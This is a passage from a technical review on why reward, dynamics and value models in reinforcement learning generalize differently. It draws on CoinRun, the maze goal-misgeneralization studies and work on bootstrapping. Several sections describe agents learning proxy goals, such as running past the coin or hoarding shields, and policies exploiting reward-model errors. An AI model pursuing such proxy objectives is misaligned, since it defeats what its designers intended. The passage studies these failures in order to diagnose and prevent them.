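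Models that predicted more accurately often did not plan more successfully, which is another case of objective mismatch. On Cube-Hop, the transformer predicted much less accurately but reached its goals three times as often. Moving through free space allows many routes to the goal, so a planner can succeed with an imprecise model. The task is also easier than moving a cube. The researchers trained no models on the variants themselves, so the table doesn't separate the effects of unfamiliarity and difficulty. A new comparison should include a reference model trained on data from the test situation, to show how much skill is achievable there.

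Tests on Push-T with *stable-worldmodel* (2026), a platform for evaluating world models, gave similar results. Prediction errors for successful and failed plans largely overlapped, even under strong shifts. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the transition probabilities can reverse the ranking of two actions.

### Coverage and prediction error in MMBench2

Hansen and Wang argue that thin coverage is the main reason why world models produce fluent but false predictions. To test this, they built MMBench2, a dataset of 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, with the true actions and rewards and a working simulator for every task. To vary the behaviour, they drew the data from experts, random actions, experts with added noise or altered actions, people at a keyboard and other sources. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 of these tasks.

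Their main measure, the gain in decibels over repeating the last frame, resembles a skill score on a logarithmic scale. On held-out data from the training tasks, the gain was about 3 decibels, which corresponds to a skill of about 0.5.

The three warning signals that they corrected for motion are computed from the world model itself:

- how much a predicted code changes when the model decodes it into an image and encodes it again
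- how much the prediction fluctuates during the steps that generate it
- how much predictions made with different random seeds disagree

Across 9,000 held-out sequences, the rank correlation between the signals and the gain over the repeated frame was about −0.80, so higher signal values went with worse predictions.

This correlation doesn't show by itself that thin coverage caused the errors, because the signals measure the model's behaviour rather than the contents of its training data. Hansen and Wang tested how well each measure identified cases where the model did no better than repeating the last frame, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The corrected signals scored 0.92 to 0.94. More direct measures of coverage scored lower, with 0.73 for distance from the training data and 0.53 for the number of training frames for the task. The amount of motion in the scene scored 0.93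 by itself.

Changing the training data provides better evidence. In the original data, 26% of the frames came from 20 of the tasks and 0.7% from another 20. Hansen and Wang continued training while sampling every task equally often. Doing this for both the encoder and the dynamics model raised the gain over the repeated frame by 0.88 decibels. Doing it only for the encoder, while giving the dynamics model the same amount of extra training on ordinary samples, raised the gain by 0.42 decibels. So about half of the improvement came from giving the dynamics model a more even sample, as did almost all of the improvement in its sensitivity to actions.

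Sampling tasks equally is a coarse way to even out coverage. For the robot, it would give the block-and-bin task as much weight as any other, but it wouldn't increase the share of drops near the rim. It also can't supply missing data, and predictions didn't improve on the ten tasks left out of training.

Collecting new data helped much more. Hansen and Wang recorded 50 attempts per task in several ways and retrained the encoder and dynamics model on each set. The results for the ten new tasks depended on the test data:

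| New training data | Gain on expert test data (dB) | Gain on human test data (dB) | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −14.2 | −10.8 | 0.276 |
| No movement | −0.1 | +1.4 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +1.7 | +3.6 | 0.228 |
| Expert | +2.6 | +3.0 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +2.2 | +5.6 | 0.362 |
| Actions chosen to raise a warning signal | +2.7 | +3.4 | 0.325 |

Models trained on random actions predicted human play better than models trained on an expert's actions, but predicted expert play worse. Training on random actions also greatly improved prediction while lowering the planning score, although each score comes from only three attempts per task. How well a dataset covers states therefore depends on the situations in a particular test.

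Reward training, by contrast, barely changed the dynamics model's gain, which was 3.14 decibels with it and 3.01 without. One would expect this if coverage is the main limit, because adding reward labels to existing transitions doesn't add new states or actions. The study didn't measure how well the reward predictions generalized, so its results can't be used to calculate the gap between dynamics and reward generalization.

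### How the test shift can favour either model

Dynamics models also fail where coverage is thin, so an experimenter can make either model look more fragile by choosing the shift. Suppose the robot has always gripped the block by its faces and dropped it into a bin on the left:

| Change at test time | Dynamics model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| The bin moves to the right | Mostly familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs |
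| The robot grips the block by its edges | Unfamiliar inputs | Mostly familiar inputs |
| Both | Unfamiliar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs |

Moving the bin is a natural test of goal misgeneralization, but it tests the reward model far more severely than the dynamics model, so a positive component gap in this test doesn't show that reward models generalize worse.

The choice of shift can even change which of a single world model's errors grows. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) tracked errors in the agent's position separately from errors in the dynamics. One shift kept the coordinates familiar but changed how the parts of the scene interacted. It raised dynamics error to 2.4–6.4 times its original level, while position error stayed about the same or fell. Widening part of the room instead raised position error to 2.1–4.9 times its original level and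 lowered dynamics error.

Better coverage can help both kinds of model. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) compared an early and a late version of the same robot policy. The early version could succeed at least occasionally from more starting situations, so its attempts covered more varied behaviour. They collected the same number of attempts with each version and trained other models on them. In two simulated tasks, value functions ranked pairs of actions correctly 53.4% and 58.9% of the time when trained on the early version's attempts, and 52.1% and 54.7% of the time when trained on the late version's. On a real robot, a world model trained on the early version's attempts predicted video about 1.1 decibels more accurately than one trained on the late version's. The differences are small and come from different tasks, so they can't show which kind of model gains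 more from coverage.

### Measuring support for each model

The researcher should first list the inputs that affect the true dynamics function and those that affect the true reward function. In a simulator, they do this by changing one input at a time and checking whether the output changes. For the robot, moving the bin changes the reward for many drops, but it changes the gripper's motion only when the gripper would hit the bin.

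*AnyGoal* uses three checks of marginal support, which a researcher can apply to each model's inputs:

- **Range:** at least 99% of the test points lie between the lowest and highest training values.
- **Mahalanobis distance:** this is the distance from the training average, adjusted for how the training data spread and correlate. At least 95% of the test points must fall within the distance that contains 99% of the training points.
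- **Density:** smoothing the training points gives an estimate of how common each value is. At least 95% of the test points must have a higher density than the sparsest 1% of the training points.

Each check can miss a gap. If the bin appears only at the far left and far right of the table in the data, a bin in the middle will pass the range check. It will pass the Mahalanobis check even more easily, because the middle is the average position. Only the density check would detect the gap. All three checks also tolerate a few unfamiliar points, which could be the grasps or drops that determine whether the task succeeds, so the researcher should run the checks on those events separately.

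For joint support, *AnyGoal* estimates the density of the full state-action combination and reports the share of test points whose density is above the threshold. This becomes difficult with many inputs. The peg task has 33, and if they were independent, only about 3% of ordinary points would lie in the middle 90% on every input. Almost every point is then unusual in some respect, often one that doesn't matter. Estimating the density over only the inputs that affect one function reduces this problem and gives each model its own score.

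An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs unfamiliar inputs poorly, so its error can give a rough measure of how far an image is from the training data. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, trained an autoencoder on the same data as a world model and made a planner avoid predicted states with high reconstruction error. In simulated tasks with rope, cloth and small particles, this brought the final states closer to the goal, though the paper tested only five scenes per task.

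Their autoencoder receives only the state, so, like any model that ignores actions, it can't detect a familiar state paired with an unfamiliar action. If their planner penalizes unfamiliar states, the agent will rarely encounter the dynamics model's worst errors, so the researcher should turn off any such penalty when collecting data to test generalization.

### Filling the gaps

Most robot datasets consist of successful demonstrations, so they need more varied actions. *PlayWorld* (2026) has real robots collect exploratory data on their own, because existing datasets can be biased towards narrow behaviour. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) adds variation in actions to the training data and trains the world model to reproduce the effects of that variation. Adding noise to an expert's actions is simpler, and Gaggar and colleagues found that it helped within a fixed budget.

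All of these can reduce the number of rewards. If noise makes the robot drop the block more often and successes fall from one in 1,000 steps to one in 5,000, a million transitions contain 200 successes instead of 1,000. The data then cover more states for the dynamics model but give the reward model fewer successes to learn from. Exploration guided by prediction error can also favour scenes with a lot of motion over scenes that the model has yet to learn.

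For the controlled question, resetting a simulator to chosen states is better because the researcher can choose each model's training data. Suppose the bin covers nine of the table's cells and can stand in four places. The reward then depends on 100 block cells and four bin positions, which gives 400 combinations, the same number as for the freely moving gripper. The researcher can visit each combination equally often, withhold 40 from each model's training data and test on those. Every block cell, bin position, gripper cell and command should still occur in the training data, so that only the combinations are new. Since 36 of the reward model's combinations earn a reward, about four of its withheld ones should too.

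With the original 10,000 combinations, equal coverage would conflict with equal density. Ten visits to each combination would take 100,000 reward labels but only 4,000 dynamics labels. A researcher who can't simplify the task should run the experiment once with equal visits per combination and once with equal numbers of labels.

Resets can also produce impossible states, such as a block that overlaps the gripper. The simulator may then push the objects apart violently, and the dynamics model learns from events that would never happen. Running the simulator for a few steps and discarding states in which objects move on their own removes most of these cases.

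### Reweighting the existing data

If collecting new data isn't possible, the researcher can give more weight to rare combinations. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) describes a method that weights each transition by

w = ν(a | s) / π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is how often the original policy took action a in state s, and ν(a | s) is how often a uniform policy would. Suppose the robot moved left 98% of the time in some state and right 2% of the time. Under a uniform policy each would have a probability of 0.5, so the weights are about 0.51 for left and 25 for right.

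The weighted data look balanced, but 1,000 transitions still contain only 20 moves to the right. For estimating an average, the weighted set is about as informative as 78 equally weighted transitions. If the robot never moved right, the weight for that action is undefined, so reweighting cannot help. Reweighting also needs an estimate of π, which is least reliable for the rare actions that get the largest weights.

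The weights have to suit the model, because balancing the actions in each state helps the dynamics model but doesn't balance the bin's positions for the reward model. Sampling rare cases more often may be safer than weighting the loss, since the effect of loss weights on a deep network can fade during training. Hansen and Wang tried both and found that sampling worked better.

### Choosing equally distant test points

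The test situations should be about equally far from the training data for both models. For each model, the researcher can take the inputs that affect the function it is trying to learn, scale them by their spread in the training data, and measure the distance from each test point to its nearest training points. Dividing this distance by the median distance for held-out data from familiar situations puts both models on the same scale.

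Suppose that moving the bin puts the reward model's inputs 12 times as far from the training data as familiar inputs, and the dynamics model's inputs 1.1 times as far. A gap between the two models on this test mostly reflects the choice of test. Moving the bin less and introducing a new grip might bring both ratios to about 4. Testing at several distances and plotting each model's skill against distance is better still. If the curves coincide, coverage can account for the gap on the original test. If the reward model's curve falls faster, something besides distance contributes.

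Equal distances don't guarantee equal difficulty. One centimetre makes no difference to the reward in the middle of the bin, but it determines the reward at the rim. It matters to the dynamics only when the gripper is about to touch something. The researcher should therefore compare ordinary points with ordinary points, and points near the rim with points near contact. Even then, the reward model might fail because it has learned a proxy goal that fits all its training data, and more data of the same kind wouldn't correct that.

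## Telling thin coverage from ambiguous rewards

Suppose the bin stayed in one place on the left of the table throughout the robot's training. At least two rules then fit every reward label: "the block is in the bin" and "the block is at this spot on the left". A *distinguishing state* is a state where two candidate reward functions that agree on most of the training data give different rewards. Here, these are the states where the bin has moved and the block is either in it or at the old spot.

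Thin coverage and ambiguous rewards can produce the same component gap, but they need different remedies. Coverage is thin when the data contain only a few states that distinguish between the candidate rules, and more data of the same kind should eventually help. If there are no such states, the reward is ambiguous, and collecting more of the same data can't show which rule is right.

### A million labels against three

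Suppose the two rules start with even odds. Each label multiplies the odds in favour of the bin rule by the label's probability under that rule, divided by its probability under the position rule. On an ordinary transition, both rules predict the same label, so the factor is 1, and the odds are still even after a million such transitions. Dense labels don't help, because while the bin stays put, the distance to the bin and the distance to the spot on the left are equal.

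Now the researcher moves the bin to the right and records three more transitions: one drop at the old spot, which earns 0, and two drops in the bin, which earn 1. If 1% of labels are wrong, each correct label is 99 times as likely under the bin rule (probability 0.99) as under the position rule (0.01). Together, the three labels raise the odds in favor of the bin rule to 99³, or about 970,000 to 1.

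A neural network may still learn the position rule, because training minimizes average error. The rule is wrong on three of 1,000,003 transitions, a mean squared error of 0.000003. If always predicting 0 has an error of 0.001, the position rule has a skill of 0.997. Correcting the rule would barely reduce the average error, so a few distinguishing states can be enough in principle to show which rule is correct and still have little effect on the network.

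The training data also fit more than two rules. In the data, "in the bin" and "at the spot" are always both true or both false, so two of the four combinations never occur. Each missing combination could earn 0 or 1, so four reward functions fit. With three features that always coincide, six of eight combinations are missing and 2⁶ = 64 functions fit. Six accurate labels, one for each missing combination, would rule out all but one function.

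### CoinRun

The best-known experiment on this problem is in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an early version of *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It used CoinRun, the coin game mentioned earlier, in which the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles and only the coin earns a reward. During training the coin was always at the far right end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. In new levels with the coin in a random place, it still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end.

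Koch and colleagues then trained agents with the coin in a random place in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of the levels. They counted how often agents died or got stuck separately from how often they reached the end without the coin. Agents reached the end without the coin less often as the share of levels with a randomly placed coin rose. According to Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, a share of 2% was enough to prevent goal misgeneralization, which is about 2,000 levels out of 100,000.

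These agents were model-free and had no reward model, so the experiment shows how they behaved but can't measure the error of a separate reward model. An agent could run past the coin because it values the end of the level, or just because it learned to move right.

Success rates alone can hide the problem. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent in *CoinRun* and found that it got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A routine that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, so most of the agent's successes could have been accidental.

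They then used a proprietary algorithm to construct explicit reward functions. It compared labelled images from training with unlabelled images from 50 levels in which the coin had moved, and produced two candidates, one corresponding to the coin and the other to the right-hand end. A person could choose between them with a single bit of information, by picking one of two images. After further training on the coin candidate, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels, compared with 65.42% for an agent that maximized the average of both candidates without anyone choosing. The single bit worked only because the algorithm had already found the right two candidates, which required images of the new situation.

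Separately trained reward models can also learn the wrong rule. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied reward models trained on people's preferences between behaviours. Features that correlated with the reward without causing it made the models worse, as did noisy preferences and missing information about the state. Policies that optimized these rewards moved into states unlike the reward model's training data, where the predicted reward was high but the true reward was low. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this problem reward confusion and relates it to CoinRun.

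### How rare distinguishing levels can be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify whole levels instead of single states. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal, and distinguishing otherwise. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, a policy that always pursues the proxy loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α. Training that only gets within ε of the best return may therefore settle on this policy whenever α ≤ ε, though the proof doesn't show how likely that is.

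To find out how often it happens, they trained model-free agents to control a mouse in small mazes. Distinguishing levels made up between 0.001% and 10% of the training levels, and ordinary training drew levels at random in these proportions.

| Task | True goal | Proxy goal | Share that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
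| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

The agents in the two cheese tasks trained for 200 million steps. At 128 steps per level, that is about 1.6 million levels, so even a 1% share is about 16,000 distinguishing levels.

The alternative to ordinary training replayed the levels on which the agent had the most *regret*, the difference between the best possible return and the agent's own. An agent that runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so it gets more practice on those levels. This resembles oversampling rare rewards, but doesn't require knowing in advance which levels matter.

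In the corner task, every regret-based method prevented goal misgeneralization at a 1% share. The most successful method also made altered copies of high-regret levels and calculated the best possible return exactly. It was robust in all three tasks at every share above zero, even 0.001%. When it had to estimate the best return from the agent's past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys and chests task. The agent rarely did well enough by chance to reveal what return was possible.

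Replay can't help when the share of distinguishing levels is zero. In that case, the copying method succeeded only when its alterations could create such levels, for example by moving the cheese. Putting more weight on existing data can therefore make up for thin coverage, but resolving an ambiguous reward requires new states and correct rewards for them.

*Keys and chests* differs from the cheese tasks in what a separate reward model could learn from the training data. Collecting a key always earned 0 in training, so a reward model would have had plenty of labels showing that keys are worth nothing in themselves. Keys were useful because they opened chests, and a policy or value function could overestimate that usefulness when keys became plentiful.

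The same is true of an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization*, in which an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple and loses 1 if a monster catches it. Shields earn no reward but destroy monsters on contact. One agent trained in 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always around. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, at the expense of apples. An agent trained in 100-step episodes, which included times without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained in 200-step episodes. An experimenter should therefore look for distinguishing states separately for the reward model and the value function.

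### What decides between tied rules

When the labels don't distinguish between two rules, the network's tendencies determine which one it learns. Koch and colleagues expect networks to learn a proxy instead of the true reward more often when the proxy is simpler, easier to predict or less sparse. They trained one agent to reach a yellow gem, then let it choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went to the star, so it had generalized by colour.

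The input format can also determine whether an agent learns the intended goal or a proxy. In the cheese-on-a-dish task, the agent's input normally included six copies of the map showing the dish's position and only one of the map showing the cheese's. With one copy of each, even ordinary training was fairly robust when only a small share of levels distinguished the goal from the proxy. The extra copies made the agent much more likely to learn the proxy, although the rewards were the same.

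In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied such choices on a larger scale. They trained model-free agents to reach an object in a maze, such as a red cross. When the cross is the only object in the maze, "reach red things" and "reach crosses" earn the same reward. The 12 objects combined three colours with four shapes. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and 96 more trained on one object and then on another, for three million steps per stage. Brown and Young then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

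The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object was enough to predict which of two objects an agent would choose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs, excluding near ties. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour, whereas colour had more influence on the yellow-gem agent. Crosses had the strongest influence and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest.

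Agents also kept some preference for features of the first object they trained on, even if the second object didn't have them. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then a red cross valued crosses much less than one that trained only on the red cross. Reaching any red object already earned the reward in the second stage, so the agent needed to learn little about the new shape.

Brown and Young fitted a 57-parameter model to predict the agents' choices from their training. Its average error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. A version that ignored the first stage had an error of 0.204, while one that used both stages but ignored their order had 0.153. Which objects an agent had trained on therefore mattered much more than their order. The study used one network design and one random seed per agent, so other networks may favour different features.

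These results are a reason to train every model from scratch when comparing reward and dynamics models, and to include the distinguishing states from the start. A model that has already learned to rely on a proxy may learn less from states added later.

### The two-slope diagnostic

To tell whether a reward model needs more labels or different ones, the researcher can vary the two separately:

1. Keep the total number of labels fixed and replace ordinary labels with distinguishing ones. The gain in off-distribution skill for each tenfold increase is the *distinguishing slope*.
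2. Keep the number of distinguishing labels fixed and add ordinary ones. The gain for each tenfold increase in the total is the *volume slope*.

The test data should contain distinguishing states that are absent from training. If they include equal numbers of drops at the old spot and in the moved bin, the skill score also indicates what the model has learned. The bin rule scores 1, and always predicting 0 scores 0. The position rule scores −1, because it is wrong about both kinds of drop, while always predicting 0 is wrong about only one.

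Suppose the robot's reward model gives these results:

| Total labels | Distinguishing labels | Off-distribution skill |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | −0.9 |
| 100,000 | 100 | −0.3 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 100 | −0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | −0.3 |

The distinguishing slope is 0.75 per tenfold increase (1.5 over two), and the volume slope is 0.05 (0.1 over two). Most of the failure therefore comes from a lack of distinguishing states. If the volume slope were steeper, the model would mainly need more labels of any kind. If both slopes were flat, the cause would probably be something else, such as noisy labels or an encoder that leaves out the bin.

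Adding ordinary labels also dilutes the distinguishing ones. In the table, 100 distinguishing labels are 1% of the smallest dataset but 0.01% of the largest, so a network trained on the largest might not learn to fit them. To test for this, the researcher can repeat the volume test with distinguishing states making up the same share of every training batch. If the slope is negative with natural sampling but flat with fixed shares, dilution caused the negative slope.

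The distinguishing states might also help only because they are unfamiliar. To check this, the researcher can add the same number of transitions in which the bin is on the right and the block lands in the middle of the table. Both rules give these transitions a reward of 0, so they add coverage of bin positions without separating the rules. If they help as much as the distinguishing states do, the problem was thin coverage of bin positions, not ambiguity.

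The CoinRun experiment measured something close to the distinguishing slope, because it changed the share of levels with a moved coin. None of these studies measured the volume slope, though Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended ordinary training on the dish task from 200 million steps to 1.5 billion. With a 0.1% share of distinguishing levels, the agent gradually stopped pursuing the dish, but at lower shares the extra training brought diminishing returns. However, longer training also adds distinguishing levels. At a 0.1% share, 1.5 billion steps include about 12,000 of them, not far below the 16,000 that were enough at a 1% share. The number of distinguishing levels may therefore matter as much as their share.

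### Is ambiguity a coverage problem or a property of objectives?

Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute proxy goals to incomplete coverage. This must be right in one sense, since two different reward functions can't fit equally well if the data include accurate labels for every possible input.

But a general measure of coverage can miss the problem. The robot's data could include every position of the block and the gripper, and a million labels, but never show the bin in a different location. Fixing the problem can also take much less than full coverage. In one version of the corner task, the training levels moved the cheese only within a limited region around the corner. Some regret-based methods still learned to find cheese anywhere in the maze, while ordinary training did poorly for every size of region.

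A learner that infers rewards from behaviour alone faces some ambiguity even with full coverage. Koch and colleagues cite earlier work that separates two kinds. No observation of behaviour can reveal the scale of the rewards. Other ambiguity arises because the learner has watched the agent in too few environments, and observing the agent in environments with different dynamics can resolve it. A reward model trained on numerical labels has only the kind of ambiguity that more varied data can remove.

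Dynamics models can be ambiguous in the same way, since a model that ignores the action can fit an expert's data as well as the true dynamics do. The distinguishing transitions are those where the action differs from the expert's usual one. Gaggar and colleagues found that noisy actions improved predictions within a fixed budget, which suggests a positive distinguishing slope for dynamics. A researcher can measure both slopes by first replacing expert transitions with distinguishing ones, then adding expert transitions while keeping the number of distinguishing ones fixed.

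If the reward and dynamics models recover at similar rates, ambiguity isn't unique to rewards, and the original gap may have appeared because the test exposed only the reward model's ambiguity. If the reward model recovers much more slowly, the researcher should run the same test on an unrewarded target, such as whether the block lands in the tray, before concluding that the problem is specific to rewards.

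Ties are probably more common in reward data, because a wrong dynamics rule goes unnoticed only if it gets nine numbers right on every transition, while a wrong reward rule has to match only one number that is nearly always 0. Sparse labels cause this problem, and the tray's labels would have it too. Wrong dynamics rules are also easier to detect after deployment, but that difference is part of the total effect. To measure the controlled effect, the researcher should first give both models enough examples to distinguish the right rule from the wrong ones.

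## Removing noise and bias from value targets

Suppose the robot's data include plenty of distinguishing states and every reward label is correct. The reward model then has accurate targets, but the value function still doesn't, because its bootstrapped targets contain its own errors and move as the network and the policy change. The dynamics model's target is a recorded next state, which stays the same. (A dynamics model that predicts codes from an encoder still in training has a moving target too, which is another reason to use the oracle state.)

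### How a small bias grows

Suppose every target is 0.01 too high because the network slightly overestimates whatever comes next. If the task never ends and γ is 0.99, the error e in the values settles where e = 0.01 + 0.99e, so

e = 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1.0.

Because the robot's attempts end, the bias k steps before the end is only 1 − 0.99ᵏ, but this still removes almost all of the robot's incentive to finish sooner. A hundred steps before a success, the true value is 0.37 and the bias is 0.63, so the estimate is 1.00. One step before the success, the estimate is only slightly higher, at 1.01.

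The usual training measure, the *temporal-difference error*, would hardly reveal the problem. It is the difference between an estimate and its target. If every value is 1.0 too high, every target calculated from those values is 0.99 too high, so the two differ by only 0.01. The squared temporal-difference error is then 0.0001, while the squared error against the true returns is 1. The experimenter therefore has to measure a value function's skill against returns.

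Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) studied this accumulation in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, using a simulated combination lock. The lock has a fixed sequence of states. In each state, one of two actions is right, and the other sends the agent back to the start. They compared an agent trained on one-step targets with one whose targets add up 64 real rewards before using an estimate. As they lengthened the lock from 256 states to 4,096, the one-step agent's performance fell faster, and its action values had large errors. On harder robot tasks, neither larger networks nor other changes to the training settings fixed the problem.

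The alternative is *Monte Carlo regression*, which trains the value function on full returns and so needs no estimate of the next state. But a full return adds up the noise in every reward. If each reward has independent noise with variance v, the variance of the return is

v(1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …) = v / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50v,

whereas a one-step target contains only one noisy reward. Targets of intermediate length trade bias against variance:

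| Real rewards in each target | Value error from a bias of 0.01 per target | Variance from reward noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1v |
| 10 | 0.10 | 9v |
| 100 | 0.016 | 44v |
| All | 0.01 | 50v |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the bias of one-step targets shrinks as the value function improves, while their variance stays low. In an early demonstration on a chain of five states, one-step learning converged faster than Monte Carlo regression and needed less data.

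Monte Carlo and bootstrapped training have the same target on average, but the noise can matter a great deal when data are limited. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compared the two methods for a model that estimates a robot's chance of success. Both distinguished successful from failed attempts about equally well, but the bootstrapped model was much better at tracking progress within an attempt. In one successful attempt, the Monte Carlo model gave high scores from start to finish. Every state in that attempt has the same outcome, so the attempt alone does not show which early states were uncertain.

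Longer targets can't correct errors in the rewards themselves. Suppose a reward model predicts 1 for every success but 0.01 on every ordinary step. If successes come once in 1,000 steps, its skill is 0.9. Yet with γ = 0.99, the discounted sum of its predictions is exactly 1 for every state on the way to a success, however far away the success is.

### What a value error says about objectives

A value depends on the reward, the dynamics and the policy, so a value error isn't independent evidence that an agent has learned the wrong objective. In the first version of DreamerV3, Hafner and colleagues trained the critic only on imagined trajectories, so its training signal came entirely through the reward model, as Lee and colleagues point out.

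If the reward predictor outputs 0.4 for every success, a critic trained in imagination will learn values about 40% as large as the true ones. The reward predictor and the critic will both have a skill of 0.64 compared with always predicting 0, but the critic's error comes from the reward predictor. The critic's values also fall if the dynamics predictor wrongly predicts that the gripper will drop the block, even if the reward predictor is perfect.

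TD-MPC, another model-based agent, learns its action values from real experience, so when its reward model misses a reward, the error doesn't enter the value targets. But its successor, TD-MPC2, trains the encoder, dynamics model, reward model and value function on one joint loss, so an encoder that leaves out the bin would harm the other three.

TD-MPC2's value estimates also have a problem related to the policy. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared them with the average return over 100 episodes. The estimates were off by 15% on a simple hopping robot, 231% on a trotting dog, and 746% and 2,159% on two humanoid tasks with 61 action dimensions.

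Lin and colleagues attribute these errors to a mismatch between two policies. A planner chooses the actions that produce the training data, but the value function estimates the return of a separate learned policy. If this policy favours a bad action that the planner avoids, the agent never tries that action, so the overestimate persists. Keeping the learned policy closer to the planner's past actions improved performance considerably, especially on the humanoid tasks.

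*Dream-MPC* (2026) describes the opposite error. When a much stronger policy chose the actions, a TD-MPC2 value function trained without a planner underestimated the returns and predicted almost the same value for every episode. Its training data probably contained no actions that led to such high returns.

The correct value is harder to interpret when the situation changes. After the bin moves, the robot's policy may still carry every block to the old spot, in which case the true value of nearly every state under that policy is about 0. A value function that accounted for the move and predicted 0.9 would be counted as wrong, even though it had learned the intended objective. Errors in the immediate reward are therefore better evidence about the learned objective than errors in the value.

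### How bootstrapping weakens generalization

Bootstrapping can also change how a network generalizes. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, split the error in a value function into patterns over the states. Some patterns are smooth, such as a gradual rise as the block approaches the bin. Others change sharply from one state to the next. They showed that, for a table of values, the error in each pattern shrinks in proportion to

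exp(−(1 − γλ)t),

where t is training time and λ measures smoothness. A pattern that is the same in every state has λ = 1, and one that flips sign at every step has λ = −1. With γ = 0.99, the flipping pattern's error shrinks at a rate of 1.99 and the constant pattern's at 0.01, about 200 times more slowly. Under Monte Carlo regression, all patterns are learned at the same rate.

A network can generalize smooth patterns most easily, but bootstrapping makes it fit sharp ones first. Lyle and colleagues argue that this pushes the network towards memorizing each state separately. They measured this by training the network on one state and recording how much its predictions for other states changed, then repeating this for many states. If the network is memorizing, each update barely changes the predictions for other states, as in a lookup table.

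In value-based agents trained on Atari video games with dense rewards, the networks generalized less between states after training than they had with random weights before it. Networks trained without rewards didn't show this decline. Denser rewards can therefore give a value function more supervision but make it generalize worse, because early targets vary more from state to state.

Lyle and colleagues then tried *distillation*, which trains a fresh network to copy the outputs of the finished one, so the copy never has to fit the poor early targets. On Atari, copies of the value networks chose actions more consistently when the researchers added noise to the images or blended two images. On ProcGen, a set of games with generated levels, they copied policies instead. The copies matched or outperformed the originals on new levels, with clear improvements in five games. This is good evidence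 about policies, but the experiments didn't measure how accurate the copied value functions were in new situations.

Later work suggests other reasons why distillation helps. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, note that Lyle and colleagues' theory explains the benefit for policies only indirectly. In their experiments, a policy controlled a simulated arm whose shoulder could be at any angle around the goal:

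| Training angles | Copies averaged | Return at training angles | Return at new angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 100 | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

Covering more angles helped a single copy more than averaging a hundred copies did. To measure the effect of bootstrapping, an experimenter should therefore train one copy on exactly the same states as the original network. Otherwise, better coverage or averaging could explain the improvement.

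In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fresh network can overcome poor targets. They trained a second value network alongside the main one, using supervised learning on the main network's targets. When the main network was small, the second network had a high error on held-out transitions, even if it was much larger. When the main network was large, even small second networks did fairly well. So the quality of the targets mattered more than the size of the network learning from them.

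Larger networks also produced better targets, which suggests that the problem Lyle and colleagues found may be less serious in large agents. However, Fu and colleagues measured temporal-difference error on data from the same distribution as the training data, so their result doesn't establish how larger networks generalize to new situations. It is also compatible with Park and colleagues' finding that larger networks didn't solve long tasks, because value error can be large even when temporal-difference error is small.

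### What next states reveal that values do not

Even a value function with perfect targets can learn less from a transition than a dynamics model does. Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a theorem about this for deterministic environments with a known reward. It compares two ways of ruling out value functions:

- **Bellman consistency:** keep every candidate value function whose estimates agree with its bootstrapped targets on the observed transitions.
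- **Model consistency:** first keep only the dynamics models that fit the observed transitions, then keep the best value function for each of them.

Model consistency leaves either the same number of candidates or fewer. The two conditions are equivalent if any state could follow any state-action pair, because observed transitions then contain no information about unobserved ones.

The proof uses an example equivalent to two lights and a countdown. The agent earns 1 if both lights are on when the countdown ends. Action A switches the left light, action B switches the right one, and waiting changes nothing. The learner doesn't know what the actions do, but it knows that neither light affects the other. With two steps left, it sees the result of each action once with both lights off and once with both on.

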